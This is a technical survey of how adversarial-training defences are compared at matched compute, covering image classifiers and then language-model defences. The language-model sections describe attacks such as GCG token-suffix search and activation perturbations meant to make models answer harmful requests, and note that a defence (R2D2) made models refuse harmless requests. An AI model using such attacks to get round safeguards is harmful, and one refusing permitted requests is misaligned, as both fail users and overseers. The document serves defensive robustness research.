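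After PGD-10 produces the attacked images, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The shift in each layer is limited to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, 0.5% in most of the experiments. The program then computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, updates them, and removes the shift.

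The attack on the weights adds one pass to each update, making 12 instead of 11, or 9% more. Wu, Xia and Wang measured about 8% more training time. They also tried five and ten steps for the attack on the weights, but robust accuracy barely changed.

Tack and colleagues compared the two methods at 200 epochs, although theirs needed almost twice as many passes. Adding the halved run makes the budgets nearly equal:

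| Method | Passes per image | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, 200 epochs | 2,400 | 80.34% | 55.39% | 49.60% |
| Consistency, 200 epochs | 4,400 | 86.45% | 56.38% | 48.57% |
| Consistency, 100 epochs | 2,200 | Not reported | 56.10% | 48.50% |

Under AutoAttack, AWP leads both the halved run, by 1.10 points, and the full run. To use exactly as much training compute as the halved run, AWP would have to train for about 183 epochs instead of 200, which would probably lower its accuracy by far less than a point. At full length, consistency regularization was about six points more accurate than AWP on unaltered images, and the halved run may well keep most of that lead.

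On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, consistency regularization beat AWP under AutoAttack by 0.23 and 0.43 points, but only with the larger budget. Its lead was much clearer when Tack and colleagues trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, where it scored 41.2% to AWP's 34.7% under PGD-100. Extra passes probably do not explain a lead that large, because long training on so few images usually causes overfitting. The stronger augmentation may explain much of it, and running AWP with AutoAugment would help show how much.

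AWP's measured gain depends on the baseline's checkpoint too. On PreAct-ResNet-18, Wu, Xia and Wang found that AWP raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 10.29 points at the last checkpoint, from 44.44% to 54.73%, but by only 2.60 points at the best one. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of the gain to reduced robust overfitting. But unlike consistency regularization, AWP clearly improved TRADES even when both runs used their best checkpoints, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17% on WideResNet-34-10.

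Addepalli and colleagues combined AWP with a consistency term and reduced computation by shortening the attack instead of the training. Their recommended version makes three copies of each image, one with crops and flips and two with AutoAugment, and takes two attack steps per copy. The total is six attack steps per image, compared with ten for plain PGD-10 and twenty for the method of Tack and colleagues. They raise the perturbation limit gradually and average the weights to keep training stable with such short attacks. They report that the method takes less computation than TRADES with AWP.

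Tack and colleagues had tried a similar mixture of one lightly altered copy and two heavily altered ones. It needed three attacks per image, yet robust accuracy under PGD-100 ended at 48.08%, more than eight points below their two-copy version. Addepalli and colleagues use separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of augmentation, so that the heavily altered images do not distort the statistics the network uses at test time.

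## How do image-classifier papers set up baselines at matched cost?

Tack and colleagues halved the epochs for consistency regularization so that it used about as much compute as plain adversarial training. Other papers shorten the attack, speed up the old and new methods in the same way, or run many methods in a common benchmark. Some only report how much compute each method used and leave the amounts unequal. Even papers that match compute carefully may match the new method to ordinary training instead of the defence it is meant to replace.

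### Fewer epochs for the new method

Shafahi and colleagues designed "free" adversarial training to take as many passes as ordinary training. The algorithm runs like this:

1. The program draws a batch of images and adds the current perturbation, which is zero when training begins.
2. One forward and one backward computation give the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. The program updates the weights to lower the loss.
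4. It moves every value of the perturbation by the full limit of 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts the result back to the limit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used the batch m times.
6. It draws the next batch and starts from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Each move is as large as the limit, so every value of the perturbation is −8/255, 0 or +8/255. The attack is also one update out of date, because the pixel gradient comes from the weights before step 3 changed them.

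Replaying each batch m times would multiply the computation by m, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8 and a plan of 200 epochs, training goes through the dataset 25 times and uses each image eight times in a row, which takes 200 passes per image and as many weight updates as 200 ordinary epochs. PGD-7 for 200 epochs would take 1,600 passes per image.

The CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under PGD-20, were:

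| Training | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| Free, m = 4 | 800 | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| Free, m = 10 | 785 | 83.94% | 46.31% |
| PGD-7 | 5,418 | 87.25% | 45.84% |

More replays take no extra time, but they lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, free training with eight replays (m = 8) reached 25.88% robust accuracy in 780 minutes, compared with 22.76% for PGD-7 in 5,157 minutes and 17.08% for PGD-2 in 2,053 minutes.

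The budgets match those of ordinary training, which has no robust accuracy to compare, and no PGD run had the same budget. A PGD-7 baseline with that budget would have trained for an eighth of the epochs, and robust overfitting makes its result hard to guess.

The experiments on ImageNet come closer to a matched comparison. With perturbations limited to 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 reached 36.32% robust accuracy in 10,435 minutes, and one trained with free training reached 31.82% in 3,016 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues then used free training on a ResNet-152, which reached 35.99%. This took roughly 7,200 minutes, about 2.4 times as long as on the ResNet-50. Free training with the larger network came within 0.4 points of PGD-2 in about 70% of the time, but the larger network also takes more computation at inference.

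Shafahi and colleagues also matched network and batch size when they compared free training with YOPO, a rival method that speeds up the attack by limiting most of its computation to the network's first layer. YOPO had used a larger network and batches of 256 images. When they retrained free training with the same network and batch size, its robust accuracy rose from 46.31% to 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO. The 1.7-point gain from changing these settings was much larger than the 0.05-point difference between the two methods.

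### The same speed-ups for every method

Wong and colleagues ran a matched PGD baseline on CIFAR-10, training PGD-7, free training and FGSM with a random start on the same network (PreAct-ResNet-18) and graphics card. They also applied the same two speed-ups to all three methods, both taken from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero by the last epoch, allowing training to finish in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which stores many numbers with half the usual bits and runs faster on newer graphics cards.

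Wong and colleagues tuned the maximum learning rate separately for each method, then trained each method for many different numbers of epochs, running a complete schedule three times for each number. The first three rows below are the shortest runs that reached 45% robust accuracy. For the last two, they timed the original papers' public code on their own hardware. In free training, each replay of the data counts as a separate epoch, so 80 epochs are ten passes through the dataset.

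| Method | Epochs | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 with speed-ups | 10 | 80 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, with speed-ups | 80 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM with speed-ups | 15 | 30 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| PGD-7, original | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 205 | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |

With the speed-ups, PGD-7 and free training needed the same number of passes and almost exactly the same time to reach 45%. Free training therefore lost the advantage it had in the original comparison, where it was about seven times faster than PGD-7. Wong and colleagues explain that free training benefits less from the cyclic learning rate.

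Most of the speed of FGSM training in "Fast is better than free" comes from speed-ups that were also applied to the baselines. "Fast is better than free" reports 6 minutes for FGSM against 80 hours for PGD, a factor of about 780. Those speed-ups alone made PGD-7 284 times faster, and switching from PGD-7 to FGSM contributed only a further factor of 2.8. FGSM was also 106 times faster than the original free training, but the speed-ups alone made free training 39 times faster.

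The 284-fold speedup for PGD-7 came from running about one-twentieth as many epochs, each about 14 times faster. The epochs were faster because the run used mixed precision and a smaller network than the WideResNets in the original papers. The smaller network probably accounts for most of the speedup per epoch, because mixed precision alone cut the time of free training on ImageNet by only about a quarter.

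Comparing the time needed to reach 45% leaves open which method is best with a larger budget. Wong and colleagues also report longer runs, all with the speed-ups:

| Method | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.17 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free, m = 8 | 20.91 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD-7 | 68.80 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

PGD-7 is 4.6 points more robust than FGSM here, which contradicts the paper's claim that FGSM training is as effective. PGD-7 took more than five times as long to train, but FGSM probably would not have caught up given the same time, since de Jorge and colleagues gained almost nothing from training the related N-FGSM for longer. FGSM is therefore the faster way to reach 45%, but PGD-7 is the better choice for reaching 50%.

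The original PGD baseline was weak. The published PGD-7 model had 45.80% robust accuracy, below the 50.69% from the shorter run, even though it used a larger network, trained for about 70 times as long and was tested against a weaker attack. Robust overfitting during the long run is a likely cause. Shafahi and colleagues used the same published model as their CIFAR-10 baseline, so free training matched a PGD model that a much shorter run could have beaten.

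On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues gave FGSM training speed-ups that they did not give free training. With perturbations limited to 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.43% accuracy on attacked images in 12.14 hours, while free training reached 43.28% in 52.20 hours, 4.3 times as long. Mixed precision would have cut free training to 38.76 hours, 3.2 times as long as FGSM training. The remaining gap still depends partly on image size, because the FGSM run started with small images and moved to larger ones. Wong and colleagues report that free training did worse with the full set of speed-ups, so leaving them out was reasonable. FGSM training was also 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

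### Fewer attack steps

Researchers can also reduce the cost of an expensive defence by shortening its attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, did this for variation regularization, which aims to protect a network against attacks stronger than those it saw in training. The loss for one image x is

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'),\, y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x',\,x''} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2$$

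where x′ and x″ are altered copies of x within the training limit and h is usually the network's output scores. The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second finds the two copies whose outputs are furthest apart and penalises the distance between them.

The program uses PGD for both terms. The second term needs two perturbations at once, so each attack step takes three passes instead of one, and the weight update also uses three images. With K attack steps, the total is 3(K + 1) passes, or 33 for K = 10. Dai and colleagues give no running times, but they say the method can take three times as much computation as adversarial training, which agrees with this count.

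They then retrained the method with a single attack step, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and limiting the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 0.5. The last column in the table counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks: one at the training limit, two with larger pixel changes, one that distorts shapes and one that changes colours. The pass counts are derived from the loss.

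| Method | Attack steps | Passes per update | Robust accuracy at the training limit | Robust accuracy, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 66.53% | 0.05% |
| Plain | 3 | 4 | 67.58% | 0.18% |
| Plain | 10 | 11 | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| Variation regularization | 1 | 6 | 67.00% | 10.09% |
| Variation regularization | 10 | 33 | 67.38% | 11.77% |

Cutting the attack from ten steps to one lowered the method's accuracy against all attacks by only 1.7 points. The one-step version still beat plain PGD-10 by almost ten points with about half the passes. Plain training with five steps would match its six passes. That baseline is missing, but it could hardly change the result, because plain training gained only 0.28 points from using ten steps instead of one.

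At the training limit, variation regularization shows no clear gain in this test. It gained more under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, with the full ten steps. Averaged over three runs, robust accuracy rose from 47.44% to 49.16% at a moderate λ, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.01% to 78.87%. The method may not be responsible for the gain in robust accuracy, because the scaling studies suggest that tripling the compute alone could add roughly 0.6 to 2 points.

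A single step did not work well under this limit because FGSM training itself performed poorly. Two or three steps, or the larger random start of N-FGSM, might solve the problem.

The reverse approach is to shorten the baseline's attack. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) takes this approach for a defence that has no attack steps. Its networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Close to a given image, the same units stay at zero, so the network behaves like a linear map plus a constant.

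For each ReLU layer ℓ, the program subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it and carries the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result, φ_ℓ, is a direction in which the network's outputs are likely to be sensitive. The training loss is

$$L(f(x),\, y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x) + \gamma\,\phi_\ell,\; \mathrm{softmax}\, f(x)\big)$$

where γ is a random number between −1 and 1, and softmax turns the output scores into probabilities. The sum penalises the network if moving its outputs along these directions changes its prediction. The method needs extra forward computations but no gradients for the pixels, so counting passes would not measure its cost well. Johnson and Rim measured time instead. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and found that one epoch of PGD-K training takes about

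$$T(K) = 5.4 + 2.65K \text{ seconds.}$$

Johnson and Rim's method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, equivalent to (12.7 − 5.4)/2.65, or about 2.8 attack steps. The nearest baseline is PGD-3, at about 13.4 seconds. They trained all three defended networks for a perturbation limit of 0.075. This limit and those below are fractions of the image's own ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | AutoAttack, limit 0.02 | AutoAttack, limit 0.075 | AutoAttack, limit 0.15 |
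|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 5.4 | 98.63% | 88.40% | 17.54% |
| Householder | 12.7 | 98.97% | 94.94% | 60.33% |
| PGD-3 | About 13.4 | 98.96% | 96.15% | 72.53% |
| PGD-40 | 110.5 | 99.02% | 96.64% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 up to a perturbation limit of 0.02. But even an undefended network classifies 98.63% of the images correctly at that limit, so the test can hardly separate the defences. PGD-3 leads by 1.2 points at the limit used for training and by 12 at twice that limit. At equal time per epoch, PGD-3 is therefore better wherever robustness matters much. Johnson and Rim acknowledge that multi-step training is stronger at larger limits, and they present as their main result that training is possible without pixel gradients.

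Equal time per epoch also doesn't guarantee equal total training time. They trained their method for up to 70 epochs from 25 random starting points and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. One epoch for all 25 takes about 318 seconds, nearly three times as long as an epoch of PGD-40. They don't state whether they chose the PGD networks in the same way.

### A common benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare when every group uses its own network, schedule and code. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty adversarial training methods, most of them single-step, in one codebase. They trained every method for 100 epochs with batches of 128, the same learning rates and no extra data. The CIFAR experiments used ResNet-18. They chose each checkpoint on held-out training images, repeated each run with three random seeds, and recorded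 training time and peak memory as well as robust accuracy.

These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs after the ± sign:

| Method | AutoAttack | Seconds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 GB |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| Free training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 GB |
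| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 GB |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 GB |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |

FGSM-RS-CS, LIET and NuAT are single-step methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting in different ways. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent run of the benchmark would be useful.

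The benchmark trains every method for the same number of epochs and records the training time, which was almost four times as long for the slowest run as for the fastest. The first four methods in the table differ by less than 10% in training time, so comparing N-FGSM with free training, which it beats by 3.4 points, is close to a fair comparison at equal training cost. Comparing LIET with PGD with averaged weights is not, because PGD could have trained for only about 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds that LIET took. With so few epochs, PGD would probably have lost its half-point lead, since Gowal and colleagues lost far more than half a point when they halved a 100-epoch run, although they used a different schedule and did not average the weights.

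Pan and Yao also plot accuracy against time and mark the methods that no other method beats on both. On CIFAR-10, these include FGSM-RS-CS, NuAT and PGD with averaged weights. The plot is useful for choosing among 100-epoch runs, but it shows only one point per method. A method that narrowly misses being marked at 100 epochs might be marked if it were trained for 60.

The choice of PGD baseline matters more than any of these differences. Pan and Yao write that they averaged the weights for every method, but they list PGD both with and without averaging. Averaging raised PGD's score by 6.2 points and its training time by only 1%. NuAT therefore beats PGD without averaging by almost six points but loses to PGD with averaging by 0.4. PGD with averaging is the fair baseline because the single-step methods also used averaging.

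Common settings can also put a method at a disadvantage. Wong and colleagues designed their FGSM training for short runs, and at 100 epochs its results varied by more than five points between seeds, which suggests that some runs suffered catastrophic overfitting. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 14.41%, below the simplest FGSM training. Tuning each method separately might change such results, but the benchmark would then have to equalise the search budget too.

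A method with a competitive training time may still need too much memory for the available hardware. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET took about 11,500 seconds and reached 19.88% robust accuracy, while FGSM-PGI took about 11,200 seconds and reached 19.55%. But LIET needed 4.6 GB of memory and FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, probably because FGSM-PGI stores information from earlier attacks. Of the two, only LIET could run on a 16 GB graphics card at these settings.

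### Cost reported but not matched

Many papers still report a speedup over a slow baseline without checking how well a faster version of that baseline would do. Johnson and Rim, for example, report that an epoch of their method is 8.7 times as fast as one of PGD-40. But an epoch of PGD-3 is about 8.3 times as fast as one of PGD-40, and at the training limit PGD-3 loses only 0.5 points. Shortening the old attack therefore gives almost the entire speedup. Readers can work this out because Johnson and Rim include the PGD-3 results, but they couldn't have done so from a comparison with PGD-40 alone.

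The table lists the designs with what each example held equal:

| Design | Example | What was equal | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs for the new method | Shafahi and colleagues | Passes, compared with ordinary training | How PGD does with the same number of passes |
| Same speed-ups for every method | Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Network, hardware, speed-ups and target accuracy | Which method is best with a larger budget |
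| Fewer attack steps for the new method | Dai and colleagues | Nothing exactly, but it used fewer passes than plain PGD-10 | Whether short attacks work under the usual pixel limit |
| Fewer attack steps for the baseline | Johnson and Rim, PGD-3 | Time per epoch, approximately | Number of epochs and runs, and larger images |
| Common benchmark | Pan and Yao | Epochs, network, data and code | How the ranking changes at equal time |
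| Cost only reported | Johnson and Rim, PGD-40 | Data and training limit | How much of the saving a cheaper baseline also achieves |

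## How is cost compared for defences of language models?

Papers on language-model defences usually count the compute per training example and leave the total budgets unequal. An image classifier usually learns its task and its robustness in the same run, so PGD-10 multiplies the compute for the entire training. A language model is defended after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text, so the defence adds compute only to the later training. In the spam-filter experiments described below, this added compute was well under 1% of the pretraining compute.

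### Attacks on text and on activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace tokens or add new ones, but can't change a token slightly the way they could a pixel value. Many attacks add a short string of tokens to the prompt and search for the string that does the most harm. The best-known search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tests many of them with forward passes, keeps the best one and repeats.

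Researchers can also attack a model by changing the numbers inside it. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and later layers turn these into more lists, called activations. Both can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The altered numbers usually match no real text, so a user could not type them into a chatbot. Training on these attacks is still useful if the robustness carries over to attacks on text.

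Papers in this field report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. For a classifier, it is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy without attack} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

A model with 95% accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has 76% robust accuracy.

An attack on a chat model succeeds if the model answers a harmful request it should refuse. Another language model usually judges the answers. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect score, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. A model trained with R2D2, an earlier defence, often refused them.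 This had not shown up in previous evaluations because they used the model's normal chat formatting in the safety tests but not in the usefulness tests.

### FLOPs per token

For a language model with N parameters that processes D tokens, a forward computation takes about 2ND FLOPs, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. With the same ratios as for image classifiers, a full training pass takes 6ND FLOPs and an attack step on the embeddings takes 4ND.

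An update with K attack steps therefore takes about (4K + 6)ND FLOPs. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and an example of 512 tokens, ND is 3.84 × 10¹². Ordinary training on that example takes 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, and ten attack steps add 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

Searching over text takes far more compute. If GCG computes one gradient and then tries 128 replacements, each step takes 4ND + 128 × 2ND = 260ND, or 65 times as much as a step on the embeddings.

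### Text search and continuous perturbations

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a chat model on attacks found with GCG. To save compute, it updates each attack only once every few training steps. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues, replaces GCG's text search with ten PGD steps on the embeddings. Both methods make a safe reply more likely and the harmful reply less likely under attack, and they also train on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

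Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward computations. One adversarial example took about 128.5 times as many with R2D2 as with CAT, and the whole training took 299 times as many. They report that CAT still gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The difference in compute doesn't undermine that result, because CAT used less.

The saving is uncertain because the comparison uses a single R2D2 model, and a much shorter R2D2 run might have been nearly as robust. Johnson and Rim's speedup over PGD-40 had the same weakness.

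### A low-rank defence and its baselines

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to reduce the compute needed for latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the activations of a middle layer. They estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two thirds of LAT's compute.

Their method saves compute in two ways. First, it freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations of one layer. The correction is "low-rank", meaning it can change the activations in only 64 directions. Second, it computes the attack on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of the neurons in certain blocks, then applies the perturbation to the full model.

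He and colleagues tested the defences on classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive. The table gives compute in trillions of FLOPs per 512-token training example. Its last two columns give the success rates of GCG and of an attack that tries random tokens, where lower is better.

| Model | Defence | Compute | Accuracy without attack | GCG | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
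| Llama-3.1-8B | R2D2 | 3,750.4 | 100% | 58% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT | 167.0 | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAT | 184.5 | 98% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 139.8 | 98% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | R2D2 | 331.2 | 96% | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT | 66.4 | 95% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT | 75.9 | 97% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Low-rank | 39.2 | 98% | 26% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | R2D2 | 161.7 | 100% | 19% | 5% |
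| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 28.6 | 96% | 14% | 1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 32.2 | 98% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Low-rank | 19.6 | 94% | 33% | 14% |

Without a defence, GCG succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases. The low-rank method used 16%, 41% and 31% less compute than LAT on the three models, but GCG's success rate was 13 to 19 percentage points higher against it than against LAT. Each rate comes from only 100 attacked examples, so differences of a few points could be chance, but these gaps are probably too large for that.

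He and colleagues did not rerun any baseline at equal FLOPs. The obvious candidate is LAT with a shorter attack. By their own formula, LAT with K attack steps takes

$$\big[14 + 2K(1+\rho)\big]\,ND$$

where ρ is the share of the model's layers that the backward computation crosses before it reaches the attacked layer. Solving for K gives the following baselines:

| Model | Low-rank method | LAT, 8 steps | LAT at nearly equal compute |
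|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 139.8 | 167.0 | 6 steps, 138.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 39.2 | 66.4 | 3 steps, 38.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 19.6 | 28.6 | 4 steps, 19.0 |

On image classifiers, Gowal and colleagues cut the number of attack steps from eight to four and lost only about two points. If LAT lost as little on text, it would still be well ahead of the low-rank method at equal compute. Nobody has shown that it would, but testing this needs no new code.

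The compute column has other weaknesses. CAT used ten attack steps, while the other two continuous methods used eight. With eight, CAT would take 153.6 trillion FLOPs on Llama, which is less than LAT instead of more. The low-rank method's figure for Llama matches the formula only if the attack runs on the full model. If the attack runs on a copy with a quarter of the neurons removed, the figure should be about 120 trillion, and the reduction in compute relative to LAT would be about 28% instead of 16%. Either the table's figure is too high or the Llama run did not use the reduced copy.

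R2D2 has the least reliable figures. Depending on the compute available, He and colleagues ran it for five rounds on Llama, seven on Qwen and four on Pythia, and they acknowledge that more rounds might help. They divide the compute used for the text search by the number of training examples. On Llama they halved the batch size, which halved the number of examples per round and roughly doubled the figure. R2D2 took 4 to 20 times as much compute per example as CAT here, far below the factor of 299, partly because this version stores attacked texts and reuses them. Because He and colleagues don't state how many training steps the other three methods took, the total budgets are unknown.

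Measured times only partly match the FLOP estimates. With eight attack steps for every method, a low-rank training step was 32% faster than a LAT step on Pythia, as estimated, but only 13% faster on Qwen, where the estimate was 41%. CAT steps took 21% longer than LAT steps on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen, although CAT's estimated compute is slightly lower.

The low-rank method has a much clearer advantage in memory, peaking at 14.8 GB on Qwen compared with 56.4 GB for LAT. Shortening LAT's attack would not close that gap, because LAT would still update every parameter. Someone with a 24 GB graphics card could therefore train the low-rank defence but not LAT at these settings.

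Searching for adversarial text during training, as R2D2 does, can also justify the extra compute. He and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to check whether two passwords match, a task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens. GCG succeeded against R2D2 in 4% of cases, against the low-rank method in 52% and against LAT in 88%. The string GCG adds is about as long as the input, and robustness to perturbed activations apparently carries over poorly to such a large change. On a spam task, however, the low-rank method did best. GCG succeeded against it in 8% of cases, compared with 11% for R2D2 and 29% for LAT.

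### Attack and defence compute across model sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the compute for attack and defence changes with model size. They turned two families of language models into classifiers: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They used six tasks, including spam detection, film reviews and password matching. They adversarially trained all the Pythia sizes and the Qwen models up to 7 billion parameters.

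In each round of adversarial training, the program attacks 200 examples with GCG and adds them to a pool. It then trains the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same attack success rate, but they used more FLOPs overall because each round took more compute. Size alone was an unreliable defence. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

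Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed more compute, but less than twice as much. An attacker who also doubled its compute would therefore succeed more often than before. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues.

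They express attack compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute, so that a large model does not look robust merely because each query takes more FLOPs. A bug in their code gave wrong FLOP estimates for Pythia, so they adjusted the plots by hand.

The result also depends on where the attacker places the added tokens. The models trained on prompts with the tokens at the end. Larger models stayed fairly robust when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model of any size reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Using more compute to train against one kind of attack may therefore give little protection against another.

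### Fixing the target instead of the budget

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments. He measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness, whereas the usual comparison measures robustness at a fixed amount of compute. He registered his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, so he could not choose a convenient target afterwards.

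His main analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on the spam task with two random seeds each. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under GCG with 128 iterations. A model also had to meet the target at the next saved checkpoint and stay within two points of its original accuracy on unaltered text. The cost includes training and the search for adversarial examples.

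All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed, B, grew with the number of parameters N as

$$B(N) = a\,N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows about 340-fold and the defence compute about 33-fold. Every Pythia model saw the same 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. The defence's share of it therefore falls as N to the power −0.40, from about 0.3% to about 0.03%. In absolute terms, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the smallest model and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for the largest.

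This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more FLOPs. The compute needed for the defence increases with model size, but more slowly than the compute needed for pretraining.

The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
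| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and in every run the training attack grew from 8 to 64 iterations. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably raised their training compute and made the exponent too low. Canale also fitted only the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, and got an exponent of 0.25. But the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the exponent.

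A fixed target can rule out a method. When Howe and colleagues trained with random tokens instead of GCG, no model got below 15% under GCG, so the compute needed to reach 10% is unknown. The target also affects the choice between methods. In He and colleagues' results for Llama, LAT and CAT meet a 10% target but the low-rank method does not. All three meet a 20% target, and the low-rank method takes the least compute per example. Both targets are easier to meet than Canale's, because He and colleagues tested with 10 rounds of GCG instead of 128.

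### Half the training

None of these four papers retrains a language-model defence for half as long with the schedule shortened to match. Howe and colleagues tested checkpoints along each run, but a checkpoint from the middle has been through only part of the schedule. The training attacks have reached only about 36 iterations by then, whereas they would reach 64 if the full schedule were compressed into half the training.

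In the closest experiment, He and colleagues instead reduced the compute for the attack by removing neurons from the copy of Pythia-1.4B that generates it. Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the compute per training step by about 20% and raised the attack success rate on film reviews from 26% to 33%. Removing half, which should save about 40%, raised it to 89%. Halving the number of attack steps reduces the robustness of image classifiers far less, probably because a short attack still follows the real model's gradient, while a heavily reduced copy gives misleading directions.

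### From small classifiers to chat models

Classifiers are convenient for studying cost because a changed label shows unambiguously that an attack succeeded, and because even a model with a few million parameters can do most of the tasks well enough to test. The results are also directly useful, since companies often use classifiers to filter harmful requests and answers.

These results are weaker evidence about chat models, which can fail in many more ways. An attacker can reword a request or spread it over a long conversation, and a judge may misread the answer. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and found that larger ones were more robust. But the developer had already given those models safety training, so the test does not show how much training their robustness required. Only the three largest refused more than 90% of the requests before any attack.

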